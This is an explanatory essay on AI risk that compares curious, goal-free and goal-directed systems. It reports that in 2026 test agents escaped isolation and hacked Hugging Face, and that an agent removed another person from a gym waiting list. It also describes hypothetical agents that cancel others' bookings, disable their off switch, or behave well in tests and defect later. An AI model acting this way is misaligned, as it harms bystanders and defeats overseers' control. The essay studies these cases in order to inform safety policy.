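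POET, a 2019 program by Rui Wang, Lehman, Stanley and Jeff Clune, also invents the problems. It keeps a collection of obstacle courses, each with a simulated two-legged walker learning to cross it. It makes new courses by altering old ones and keeps those that are neither too easy nor too hard for the current walkers, giving priority to the ones that differ most from earlier courses. It also regularly tries walkers on each other's courses. One walker that had learned to shuffle along flat ground on its knee moved to a course with stumps, where it had to learn to stand up. When it returned to the flat course, it was faster than before. Walkers that the researchers trained directly on some of the hardest courses failed to cross them.

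AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, works on problems that people choose, and it can't switch to a more interesting one on its own. A user supplies a working program, marks the parts the system may change, and writes an evaluation function that scores any new version. AlphaEvolve then uses language models to improve the program. It found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs. It also improved the scheduling of jobs in Google's data centres enough to recover about 0.7% of the company's computing power.

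In the last three cases, the designer seems to have supplied much of the curiosity. Lehman and Stanley counted two robots as behaving differently if they finished in different places. If they had compared wheel speeds instead, the search might have collected endless ways of spinning on the spot. POET's designers chose the kinds of obstacle, and the program can only produce obstacle courses. With AlphaEvolve, a person has to notice that a problem is worth solving and find a way to score the answers.

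A machine could in turn take over the designer's role of judging what is interesting. Hughes and colleagues suggest that language models could judge novelty and learnability, as they did in an earlier system called OMNI. Such a model might only predict whether an expert would find a question interesting, and a scaffold could then send the highest-rated question to another system to solve. The combination would keep setting itself new problems, and so would be curious as a whole, even if no trained network in it had a goal of learning. Although this approach would inherit people's blind spots, it seems a more likely route to open-ended AI research than training a network from the start on an intrinsic reward, because existing models have already learned a great deal about what people find interesting.

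Results from 2026 suggest that AI has advanced further at solving problems than at posing them. Genewein and colleagues cite a single batch of hundreds of AI-written mathematical manuscripts, many of which a proof checker could verify. In *ARC Prize 2026*, Faisal (2026) reports the ARC Prize team's view that leading systems can work exhaustively through open problems once somebody has stated them formally. The team is designing a fourth test, ARC-AGI-4, for what it calls the invention gap, meaning tasks that require new ideas rather than applying known ones.

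### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, the third test, comes closer than most to measuring curiosity. Its games come without instructions, and players choose their targets partly from their "own intrinsic drive", according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition*. Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and they are turn-based, so fast reactions don't help. An easy first level lets the player discover how the controls work, and later levels combine new rules with old ones.

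The score rewards players for learning from few moves. For each level that a system completes, it is:

S = min(1.15, h / a)²

- h is the number of actions that a typical successful person took on a first attempt.
- a is the number of actions that the system took.

A system that takes twice as many actions as the person gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more, and the score for a whole game is capped at 100%. Thinking doesn't lower the score, because only moves in the game count as actions.

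ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported scores of 100% for human players and 0.26% for leading AI systems when the test came out in March. Ten people tried each game, and *ARC-AGI-3* counts a game as solvable if at least two of them finished it. The designers sent back games that failed this standard, so the human score was guaranteed to be 100% and doesn't mean that a typical person could finish every game.

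Scores then rose quickly, as the table shows. In the standard setup, a model keeps only the notes it selects to carry forward to the next move. With a provider's adapter, it also keeps its hidden reasoning and a summary of earlier play.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | With the provider's adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
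| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the July figure. Faisal reports the December figures and adds that Claude Fable 5.2 leads in the standard setup with 81.2%.

Memory explains a large part of the difference between the columns. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.6 scored three times as much when it could retain its reasoning and condense long histories. With these settings, it finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level in the official setup. The low scores in the spring were therefore weaker evidence of an inability to explore than they seemed.

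ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra, with the adapter, used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. It invented a shorthand for each game to record where objects were, what each control did and which moves should come next. ARC Prize had been wrong to expect that AI systems would need much more exploration than people even after they learned to finish the games.

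Some critics argue that the games don't require intelligent exploration. Liew (2026, *Explore Before You Solve*) claims that simple strategies can win all 25 public games, ten of them with a single blind action and eight by repeating one action between 50 and 200 times. These claims are doubtful because Liew's own random player won none of the 25 games with 200 actions in each, and he found that in 18 games a click without coordinates caused an error that the software recorded as a win. Since every game has at least six levels, many of the one-action wins probably come from this kind of error or from counting something less than finishing the game as a win.

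The study by Rudakov and colleagues is better evidence for the criticism. Their program divides the screen into patches of colour, tries the patches that look most like buttons, and maps which action leads from which screen to which. It then goes to the nearest screen with an untried action. It doesn't learn anything in the usual sense, but it solved a median of 30 of 52 levels on six preview games. The best entry based on a language model at the time did slightly worse than random play on the three private games.

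This shows that a long search could complete many levels in the preview, when the number of actions mattered only as a tiebreaker. It is weaker evidence about the final test. Rudakov and colleagues' program could take up to 96,000 steps per game, and under the present formula a player that needs 1,000 actions where a person needs 10 gets 0.01% for the level. ARC Prize also acknowledges that the public games are easier than the private ones it uses for official scores.

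However, ARC-AGI-3 is weaker evidence about curiosity than its description suggests. The prompt that every model receives includes the sentence "Your goal is to win", so a model doesn't need an intrinsic drive to start exploring, because exploring is the best way to find out how to win. Rudakov and colleagues add that curiosity might not help, because the most interesting situations in an unfamiliar game may have nothing to do with its goal. ARC Prize itself says that the games have fixed rules and definite endings and don't represent the open-endedness of the real world.

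A better test of curiosity would put a model in a large environment with no way to win, give it no goal, and check after a month whether it was still discovering new things. A model that did nothing would fail this test even if it could beat every game in ARC-AGI-3. The test would still not show that open-ended learning needs a curious learner, since a short scaffold that repeatedly prompted the idle model with "what should we investigate next?" might be enough to keep it working.

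### Curiosity as a goal

An agent that maximises information gain is goal-directed, even though its goal is only to know more. It also has reasons to pursue the usual instrumental goals, such as avoiding shutdown and acquiring better instruments and more computing power, because these let it learn more.

Curiosity alone also gives an agent no reason to avoid harm. Suppose an agent in the control room of a dam finds an unlabelled switch and thinks there is a 2/3 chance that it works a light and a 1/3 chance that it opens the floodgates. Flipping the switch would give the agent 0.918 bits of information, and so would asking an engineer who knows the answer. An agent driven only by curiosity would therefore have no preference between the two, even though flipping the switch could flood the people downstream.

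In other respects, curiosity is milder than many goals. Unlike an agent that wants paperclips, which can always use more, an agent that wants information runs out of reward once its beliefs are certain. In the example with two hypotheses, this happens after a single action, and the agent then gains nothing by staying in operation. Learning everything about the real world would take far longer, so this limit is reassuring mainly for agents that are curious about a small subject.

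The choice of intrinsic reward also matters. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) contrasts information gain with empowerment, which measures how much an agent's actions determine the future states of its surroundings. An agent that maximises empowerment seeks control for its own sake, whereas an information-seeking agent seeks control only when it helps with an experiment. An agent that seeks prediction error might prefer to break things or watch static, because broken pieces and static are both hard to predict.

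Developers can also keep curiosity within narrow limits. They can use it as a reward bonus while training a model in a simulator, although the finished model may keep some tendency to explore. They can also use information gain only to rank a list of approved experiments, much as a scaffold could for Scientist AI. A program that picks the most informative experiment from such a list, and gets credit only for that day's result, has little to gain from acquiring resources or resisting shutdown, unlike an agent that has to learn as much as possible over many years by any means it can find.

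## Dangers of broad systems without goals and of narrow strong optimisers

A system with no reason to resist shutdown can still do great harm. An oracle that answers every question correctly will also answer a poisoner's questions, and a trading program that models only one market can help crash it. Neither needs aims of its own to be dangerous, so showing that a system lacks them doesn't show that it is safe.

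The table compares these hazards with those of a system that is both broad and goal-directed. A strong optimiser is a system that searches very effectively for whatever scores highest on a fixed measure.

| System | Cause of harm | Possible scale | Warning signs | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad, without goals | Someone uses it to attack others | From one victim to a mass attack | Suspicious requests; novices succeeding at expert tasks | Refusals, checks on users, control of dangerous materials |
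| Broad, without goals | People trust a wrong answer | One decision, or many if everyone asks the same system | Errors in spot checks; users who stop checking | Stated probabilities, independent checks |
| Broad, without goals | A small group uses it to gain power | A country or more, perhaps permanently | A few people control the best systems in secret | Laws, treaties, shared control |
| Narrow strong optimiser | It pursues a badly chosen measure very fast | Usually one domain | The score rises while results get worse | Better measures, limits on speed and size, automatic stops |
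| Broad and goal-directed | It works around its operators | In the worst case, all of society | Cheating, deception and unauthorised access, which it may hide | Different training, containment, monitoring |

### Breadth without goals

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which covers research on misuse published before December 2025, describes strong evidence that criminals and state-sponsored attackers use AI for hacking. In November 2025, an AI developer reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80 to 90% of the work of a break-in, leaving only the critical decisions to people. It is harder to establish whether AI has made such attacks more common or more severe, since better detection would also increase the number of known attacks. The break-in involved a system that could act, so it doesn't show what an attacker could do with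 an AI that only gives advice.

Studies of biological and chemical weapons come closer to the oracle case, because they often test how much good advice helps. One model did better than 94% of experts at finding faults in virology laboratory procedures. Early trials found that AI gave novices little or no advantage over an internet search. A later trial used models without the relevant safeguards and found that the models helped substantially with tasks that stood in for the real steps of making a weapon. A novice would still need equipment, restricted materials and practical skill, and experts disagree about how much these barriers still protect people. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they couldn't rule out that the models would help a novice make a weapon.

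AI persuasion seems to work better in experiments than outside them. In a study with almost 77,000 participants, conversations with AI moved people's views on policy issues by about 12 percentage points. But only about 1% of the content flagged as misleading on social media comes from AI, and it often costs more to get a message in front of people than to write it.

Making a system more honest does not reduce misuse, because an attacker wants true answers. Suppose an attack takes five steps and an amateur has a 50% chance of getting each one right. The attack will succeed about 3% of the time. If accurate advice raises the chance at each step to 80%, the attack will succeed about 33% of the time, whereas a system that lied about one of the steps would protect the victims.

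Honesty can help indirectly, since an honest estimate of harm makes a better guardrail. But the guardrail protects people only while whoever controls the system leaves it on. As Bengio told Wiblin, someone who wanted AIs to replace humanity could remove it.

Honesty does more to prevent harm from misplaced trust, but an honest system can still be wrong without its users noticing. The safety report describes an experiment in which a model tried to mislead 108 people working with 40,000-word documents. Their error rate rose by 40 percentage points. Checking an answer takes much longer than accepting it, so people might also miss an honest predictor's accidental mistakes. Many users could also receive the same mistake, which doesn't usually happen with human advice. If a thousand doctors ask one system for a dose, they may all get the same wrong answer, whereas they would get a mixture of good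 and bad advice if each asked a colleague.

People can also lose control by trusting an AI, even if none of its answers are wrong. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, describe a passive loss of control, in which competition and confidence in AI lead people to hand over important decisions until nobody can oversee those decisions effectively. A board that always accepts an oracle's advice has nearly reached this point, even if the oracle has no goal concerning what the board does.

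Bengio thinks a seizure of power by a small group is more likely than an accidental loss of control. He fears that such a group could use AI to watch the population, shape public opinion, find its opponents and develop new weapons, and that the group would be harder to remove than the dictatorships of the twentieth century. As a remedy, he proposes that countries agree to develop advanced AI safely, not to use it to dominate others, and to share its benefits.

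Someone who doubts that Scientist AI would work, or that companies would adopt it, has less reason to think loss of control is the smaller danger. Also, a group with only an oracle would still need soldiers, police and officials to carry out its plans, and some of them might refuse. AI agents could take over much of that work, so goal-directed systems would probably make it easier to seize power, even if they were perfectly obedient.

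### Strong optimisation without breadth

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by 5 to 6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. Some shares briefly sold for a cent. In their report on this "flash crash", staff of the two US market regulators traced the events to a program that an investment company had started at 2:32 pm to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, whose price follows an index of large US companies. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how little time had passed.

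This rule makes sense when heavy trading means that many people want to buy. If 10,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the program would sell about 900 in the next. But that afternoon, high-speed trading programs were buying contracts and selling them to one another within seconds. If this raised the volume to 50,000, the selling program would sell about 4,500, even though no new buyers had appeared. The selling program finished in about 20 minutes, whereas the company had once taken more than five hours to sell the same number. Futures prices began to recover after the exchange's computers automatically stopped trading for five seconds.

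Researchers have disputed how much of the crash this one program caused. Navinder Sarao, a British trader, later pleaded guilty to fraud and to placing orders he meant to cancel, and US authorities said those orders had contributed to the crash. Even so, the selling program clearly shows how a measure can work in ordinary conditions and fail when other programs change what it indicates. The program could lower prices without having that as a goal, and it was far too simple to form such a goal.

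Recommendation systems cause harm more slowly. Many choose the posts or videos that a user is most likely to click on, share or keep watching, because companies can easily measure this engagement and sell advertising against it. Smitha Milli and colleagues compared the posts that Twitter's engagement-based system chose for users against the newest posts from accounts those users followed. The system chose more posts that expressed anger or attacked the other political side, and users did not prefer the political posts it chose.

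The wider effects are less certain. During the 2020 US election, Andrew Guess and colleagues gave some Facebook and Instagram users a feed that showed the newest posts first. After three months these users had spent less time on the sites, but they were not measurably less polarised. The choice of measure affects what people see. But three months may be too short to change their politics, or the feed may have too little influence on them.

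"Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery" (2022) describes a program that normally designed possible medicines and penalised those it predicted to be toxic. As a demonstration for a conference on chemical and biological weapons, Fabio Urbina and three colleagues made it favour toxicity instead. Within hours it had proposed thousands of molecules that it predicted to be highly toxic, including some known chemical weapons.

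The researchers made none of these molecules, and anyone with such a list would still have to make a molecule from it and use it. But the experiment shows that a narrow optimiser can be as open to misuse as an oracle. The program searched as well for poisons as for medicines, much as AIXI plans equally well when someone reverses the sign of its reward.

None of these systems could plan against the people running it. Bengio and colleagues' 2025 paper on Scientist AI lists three ways to make an AI system less dangerous: narrow its knowledge, limit its actions, and shorten the period over which it plans. The selling program's only action was to choose how many contracts to sell. The drug program modelled molecules and had no information about chemists, laboratories or off switches. More computing power would have let it search through more molecules, but it would still only have produced a list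 of them.

A narrow system can nevertheless learn to avoid controls that it can't represent. For example, a bank might stop any trading program that loses more than $1 million in an hour, and train its programs by reinforcement learning on their yearly profit. Training may then favour programs that spread a large loss over several hours, since the bank won't stop them. Such a program would get around the bank's safety rule without representing the bank at all. A recommendation system can similarly learn to change its users' interests, as Krueger and colleagues found in simulations. Narrowness makes deliberate resistance very unlikely, but operators still have to check what the training has rewarded.

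Harm from a narrow system spreads widely when other systems respond to it faster than people can. In 2010 the fall moved from the futures market to individual shares because many traders and programs dealt in both. Harm also spreads widely when one system serves very many people. If a recommendation system with a billion users seriously harms one in 10,000, it harms 100,000 people, though hardly anyone will see a pattern among their friends. Harm can also spread when the output remains usable after the program stops, as a list of toxic molecules does. Automatic pauses work well against fast reactions between systems but do nothing about output that already exists.

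### Capability, planning and strategic awareness together

Some hazards do seem to require both breadth and goal-directedness. In "Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?" (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers systems that meet three conditions:

- advanced capability: the system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power today, such as scientific research, hacking, persuasion or military strategy;
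- agentic planning: it makes plans using a model of the world and carries them out in pursuit of its objectives;
- strategic awareness: its model represents fairly accurately what it could achieve by gaining or keeping power over people and its surroundings.

An example is a system that behaves well during safety tests so that its developers will release it, and then does something they would have forbidden. It would need strategic awareness to recognise what the tests are for, planning to choose its behaviour for its later results, and enough capability to keep up the pretence and benefit from it. An oracle that only predicts might describe this strategy perfectly if asked, but it wouldn't follow it. A drug-design program would never generate such a strategy, and a weak agent might try it and give itself away. Copying itself to avoid shutdown, or quietly collecting money and passwords for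 later use, would need the same combination of abilities. Such steps serve the instrumental goals that Omohundro and Bostrom described.

Carlsmith didn't think that meeting the three conditions would make a disaster certain. He estimated the probability of one by 2070 by multiplying six judgements, each of which assumes that the earlier ones are true:

1. Building such systems will be possible and affordable (65%).
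2. People will have strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. It will be much harder to build ones that don't seek power in unintended ways than ones that do but are still attractive to use (40%).
4. Some of them will seek power in ways that cause more than a trillion dollars of damage (65%).
5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe (95%).

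The product is about 5%, and Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10%. These are one person's judgements about events with no close precedent, so the list is more useful than the total. Someone who thinks training can reliably prevent unwanted aims can accept his first two estimates and still reach a much lower final probability.

### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents attacked a real company without human instruction. According to *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026), OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software weaknesses. The models broke out of their isolated computers and reached the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, might have material that would help with the test, and they broke into its systems to get it. About 1,200 agents had worked together, and about 700 took part in the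 attack, according to *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026).

The immediate damage was limited. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" and promised more isolated test computers, stricter alignment requirements and closer monitoring of its models' reasoning. Booth describes two other cases from that year. In one, an Anthropic model gained access it wasn't supposed to have, which the company realised when the model emailed a researcher. In the other, OpenAI shut down another internal system after discovering that it had escaped its isolated environment.

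According to the safety report, nobody had reported an attack carried out autonomously from start to finish, but this was no longer true five months after its publication. People disagree about the main lesson of the July attack. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who once worked for OpenAI as a contractor, told Booth that such test environments are notoriously insecure, and that this one was never truly sealed because the models could use a service for downloading software. By contrast, nuclear plants often physically disconnect their critical systems from the internet. Bengio, in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, puts more weight on training. He argues that trial and error produces systems that act as if they were still seeking reward, and that larger models trained for longer are better at searching for ways to get it. He concludes that such incidents could become more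 severe.

These explanations are compatible. Better isolation might have stopped the attack, but weak isolation doesn't explain why the models tried to get out. OpenAI compares their cheating with that of an older program that learned to play a boat-racing game but kept collecting the same targets for points instead of finishing the race. In both cases, what earned a high score differed from what the developers wanted. But the racing program could only drive a boat, whereas the models of 2026 could reason about where useful material might be and then get it.

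The attack shows advanced hacking ability and a great deal of planning, but it is less clear how much strategic awareness the agents had. They gained access to other people's computers to do well on a test, which doesn't establish that they wanted lasting power or understood what they could do with it.

The warning was also easy to miss. An OpenAI employee told Booth that the company didn't monitor models during tests by default. New laws in California and New York require companies to report safety incidents only if they risk more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. OpenAI therefore had no legal duty to disclose an attack that it considered a warning to the world.

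### How strong the research evidence is

In their 2026 review, Uuk and colleagues rated the evidence for loss of control as limited. They examined 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to it, such as deception, self-preservation and the ability to copy oneself. Three of the researchers judged whether each study measured the right property, whether it covered all of that property, and whether its results would hold outside the laboratory.

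The review rated six of the eight properties "weakly plausible" and reached the same verdict overall. That rating describes the quality and direction of the evidence and doesn't mean that loss of control is unlikely. The studies on copying contradicted each other. The evidence tended to count against situational awareness, which is a model's ability to know and use facts about itself and its circumstances. This property is closely related to strategic awareness. Strategic deception had the most evidence, but in many of those experiments researchers had told the model to pursue a goal at all costs or had otherwise pushed it towards deceiving.

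The review includes no systems released after mid-2025, so it leaves out all the incidents of 2026. Uuk and colleagues found that every study left behaviour in the real world uncertain. The July attack lacks the controls of an experiment, but it partly fills that gap, mainly for cheating and autonomous action. It provides much less evidence about self-preservation, because the agents' apparent aim was to pass a test.

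The ratings also depend on how strict the judges are. Under stricter standards, most of the properties would be rated "speculative", and under more generous ones, agency and strategic deception would be rated "highly plausible". Uuk and colleagues add that there may be no responsible way to get realistic evidence about the most dangerous properties, since a fully realistic test of whether an AI can escape would have to let it try.

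### Whether the combination is worse than the sum

Many people who worry about advanced AI believe that breadth and goal-directedness are more dangerous together than the sum of their separate dangers. This is almost true by definition for hazards that need both. If neither an oracle nor a drug-design program can secretly resist its operators, their risks of doing so add up to zero, and any chance that a broad agent will resist is greater than that.

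The combination may also worsen hazards that exist without it. With an obedient agent, a criminal can attack a thousand targets at once instead of personally carrying out each step an oracle suggests. A bad measure is also more dangerous when the system pursuing it can use any method it can find. The boat-racing program and the models that attacked Hugging Face differ in roughly this way, and in many others.

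Breadth can, however, make a goal-directed system safer. Unlike the program of 2010, a broad trading agent could recognise that the market was collapsing and that its owner would want it to stop. The agent would also have to act on what its owner wanted, but developers can train for that in a system that understands instructions and exceptions, whereas a narrow program will keep applying its formula in situations its designers didn't consider.

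Goals can also reduce misuse. A pure predictor has no preference about who uses its answers, so other software or people must decide whom to refuse. An assistant that has learned to avoid helping with attacks may refuse on its own, and may notice when someone has split a dangerous request into harmless-looking parts. People can still trick such assistants, but adding a good goal to a broad system could prevent more harm than it causes.

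Uuk and colleagues therefore seem right to leave open whether properties that look dangerous separately would raise or lower the risk when combined. Narrow systems have probably done more harm so far than broad agents have, but that doesn't settle the question either, because companies have used narrow systems for much longer and on a much larger scale.

The claim is most convincing about the worst outcomes. When a narrow system fails, people can usually switch it off, as the exchange did for five seconds in 2010, and then repair the damage. When people misuse an oracle, others can try to stop them, though they may be too late or too weak. A broad agent that worked against its operators could interfere with the repair, so even a small probability of this could outweigh many recoverable failures that happen more often. But permanent rule by a small group would also be hard to reverse, and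 it could happen with AI systems that did exactly what they were told.

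## Whether a general system without goals would stay that way

A predictor that works as Bengio intends would not turn into an agent by itself, but people could make it part of one in an afternoon. They would need only a short program that repeats four steps:

1. List some possible actions.
2. Ask the predictor how likely each action is to achieve a goal.
3. Carry out the action with the highest probability.
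4. Add the result to a record, and start again.

At each turn t, the program chooses:

aₜ = arg max over a of P(G | do(a), hₜ)

Here G is the statement that the goal has been achieved, hₜ is the record so far, and "do" again marks an action the system itself takes. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) describes current agents in a similar way. Software called a harness, much the same as a scaffold, connects a fixed language model to a computer and runs the two in a loop until the agent halts.

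### Four turns of the loop

Suppose a charity needs a hall for Saturday and runs this program with an honest predictor and another model that generates the possible actions. The table shows the highest-rated action at each turn, and its numbers are invented.

| Turn | Highest-rated action | Chance that the charity gets a hall | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Email the town hall | 85% | A choir has already booked it |
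| 2 | Email the school | 80% | The school has shut its hall for repairs |
| 3 | Check the town hall's website for cancellations | 72% | There are none, but the site lets anyone cancel any booking |
| 4 | Cancel the choir's booking and take its place | 95% | The charity gets the hall |

The charity could also try to hire a hall in the next town, with a 70% chance of success. At turn 3, the program rates checking the website slightly higher because it costs nothing and leaves the other hall available. By turn 4, it has learned about the flaw in the website, so it cancels the choir's booking.

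The predictor answered every question honestly and would have advised the choir just as well. But the complete system returned to the same goal after three setbacks, which is roughly what Soares means by wanting something. The system's memory was in the record that the program passed back to the predictor. Its goal was in the program's question, which mentioned only the charity, so the choir lost its booking.

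A real agent did something similar in 2026. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, describe an Australian who was fourth on the waiting list for a gym class and asked an agent whether it could move him up. The agent found that the booking system didn't check who was cancelling a reservation, and tested this by removing the person at the front of the list. The user immediately asked it to undo the change, but it couldn't. The agent used an ordinary language model, so the case is evidence about what a narrowly stated goal can lead to, not about Scientist AI.

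The loop can also produce instrumental goals. Suppose a job takes a month, the program succeeds 87.5% of the time if it keeps running, and there is a 20% chance that someone will switch it off before it finishes. Its chance of success is 0.8 × 0.875, or 70%. Disabling the off switch would raise this to 87.5%, so a program that compares only these two numbers will disable it, even though the predictor has no preference about staying on.

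### An agent built from Scientist AI

Critics had thought Bengio's predictor would be too easy to turn into an agent. When Wiblin raised this in an interview for 80,000 Hours, Bengio replied that he now plans to do it himself. He said people are demanding agents, so after the guardrail he wants to build an agent with the same kind of safety guarantee. The system would use the predictor to estimate how likely an action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal.

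In the hall example, the safety goal might be that nobody wrongly loses a booking. Cancelling the choir's booking has a 95% chance of getting the charity a hall, but perhaps a 1% chance of achieving both goals. Hiring the hall in the next town has about a 70% chance of achieving both, so the program would do that instead.

This protects the choir only if the predictor estimates the harm correctly. Suppose it mistakenly rates one harmful action in 10,000 as safe. A program that considers ten harmful actions has a 0.1% chance of finding such a mistake, but a program that searches 100,000 will almost certainly find one. Bengio compares this to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a chatbot's safeguards. He thinks no guardrail could stop a policy trained separately to defeat it.

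His first protection is to have the system estimate how far it can trust each answer and reject an action when that estimate is low. His second is to train the policy and the guardrail together, as one network that answers two kinds of question. Developers could then avoid pushing the policy towards actions whose harm the guardrail can't judge well.

Joint training would remove an adversary, but the agent and its guardrail might still share the same errors. If the network misclassifies a harmful action as harmless, it may both propose the action and approve it with high confidence. Wiblin suggested in the same interview that a monitor built very differently from the agent it checks has the advantage of independence. Much of that independence is lost when the agent and its guardrail share a network.

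Bengio expects the agent to keep one kind of safety. If a harm is so hard to bring about that an untrained network could cause it only by extraordinary luck, the agent would be very unlikely to cause it through goals that nobody gave it. But the proof that he and his colleagues published three months after the interview covers only the predictor, so the guarantee for the agent is still a research aim.

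The complete system no longer lacks goals, because it pursues whatever its user asks for. The guarantee also does not cover misuse. In the charity's program, a user could remove the protection by deleting a few words from a question.

Lu and Bengio treat the predictor as one of several layers of protection. In their example, a scaffold proposes installing a software patch. The predictor estimates how likely the patch is to fix a flaw, interrupt an essential service or introduce a new weakness, and the system compares these estimates with preset limits. Other software controls what the agent can access, and people approve the riskier actions. Using several layers seems wise, since some of these checks wouldn't share the network's mistakes. But each approval takes someone's time, and customers have reasons to want fewer.

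### The pressure to remove people from the loop

Suppose an agent does a job with 200 steps and spends ten seconds on each, finishing in 33 minutes. If a person takes a minute to approve each step, the job takes nearly four hours, and at $60 an hour the approvals cost $200. The approvals are worth paying for only if they prevent more than $200 of damage on average.

If one job in 20 would end in a $10,000 accident without approval, and approval prevents every such accident, it saves an average of $500 per job. If the agent improves and only one job in 200 would go wrong, approval saves $50, and a sensible customer will stop paying for it if it costs more than that. Greater reliability can therefore lead people to give up supervision even when the remaining accidents are just as bad. The customer has even less reason to pay if an accident mostly harms other people, as the choir's lost booking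 did.

Genewein and colleagues describe the same pressure in training, where human feedback is also slow and expensive. They add that systems corrected less often rely more on their internal objectives, which makes them more likely to pursue instrumental goals in unintended ways. In *Avoiding Uncontrolled Agency with the Scientist AI*, Bengio likewise attributes the rapid growth in agents' abilities partly to the commercial value of automating human tasks. Gwern's argument that acting improves a system's answers gives developers another reason to build agents.

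In a passage headed "Does AGI have to be 'agentic'?", Genewein and colleagues accept that high cognitive ability can in theory exist without agency. They mention oracles, Scientist AI and "myopic" systems, which aim only at immediate rewards and so might avoid some instrumental goals. But they expect economic and practical pressure to reduce human oversight and conclude that the most impactful systems will probably combine these abilities in "fully autonomous agents".

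This is a forecast about what people will build, so it doesn't rule out a general system without goals. It also allows such systems to remain in use in less prominent roles, though Genewein and colleagues warn that an oracle with the goal of reducing its future errors might manipulate users into asking easier questions.

It is hard to say how far the change has gone. Lu and Bengio write that AI is moving from chatbots that answer one question at a time to agents that decide how to achieve a goal, but they give no figures. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that 77% of business use of its models through its programming interface consisted of delegating tasks, compared with about half of the use of its chat product. These figures are over a year old and come from one company. They count short delegated tasks as well as long-running agents, so they are better evidence that users are willing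 to delegate than that AI is becoming more autonomous.

### Proposals to keep the properties apart

Governments might preserve the separation if customers will not. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, defines AGI as the combination of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). He wants governments to prevent systems that combine all three at or above the level of the most capable people, but would allow those with one or two. The chapter *Engineering the future* gives as examples an auction bidding program (autonomous only), a small language model (general only) and AlphaGo (capable but narrow). An intelligent, general oracle has two of the properties, so he would permit it but manage it carefully.

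Aguirre proposes legal limits on the computing power that developers use to train and run AI, with security features in the chips to enforce them. Developers who combined the three properties would be strictly liable for any harm, so a victim wouldn't have to prove negligence. Those who built more limited systems could get protection from this liability. Riskier systems would also need stronger evidence of safety before release.

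In "Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" (2025), Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at Hugging Face argue that risks to people grow as users hand over more control to AI agents. They oppose agents that can write and run their own code beyond set limits. They cite a false alarm in 1980, when American computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles on their way. People checked the warning against other systems and found it was wrong.

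Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a much broader bill in September 2026, which has not become law. According to Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the ban would cover two kinds of system:

- AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so;
- AI that is capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing the US government.

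A new federal agency would also supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as subverting shutdown commands or carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks. Advanced development would pause until the agency had rules in place. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face the "corporate death penalty", in the summary's words.

The proposals differ most clearly in how they would treat the oracle. Aguirre and Mitchell would allow it, although Aguirre's limits on computing power might rule out a very large one. Sanders and Casar's bill would ban it, because the first part of its definition concerns ability and doesn't mention autonomy. The bill therefore would not distinguish generality from goal pursuit. Its sponsors could defend this by pointing out that it is easy to add a loop to an oracle, but the ban would also cover the systems that Aguirre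 and Bengio want built instead.

### Objections to such rules

Critics object first to the bill's definitions. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. This is a serious objection to the word "superintelligence", since a system that merely matches people would qualify, but it is less clearly an objection to the policy. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) reports that the bill would pause advanced development, so its sponsors might welcome a rule that affects current systems.

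It is also unclear how the bill would treat dangerous abilities. The summary describes an agency that would supervise their removal, but Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’* quotes a statement from Sanders's office that the bill would outlaw systems that have them. A company whose model sometimes avoids shutdown would need to know whether it had to repair the model or destroy it.

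Autonomy is hard to define because it comes in degrees. An agent might work for an hour and then show a person a one-line summary to approve. Instead of deciding whether this is "full" autonomy, lawmakers could regulate specific permissions, such as spending money, running new code or operating for more than a set time without approval. The limits would be somewhat arbitrary, as speed limits are, but developers could tell whether they were breaking them.

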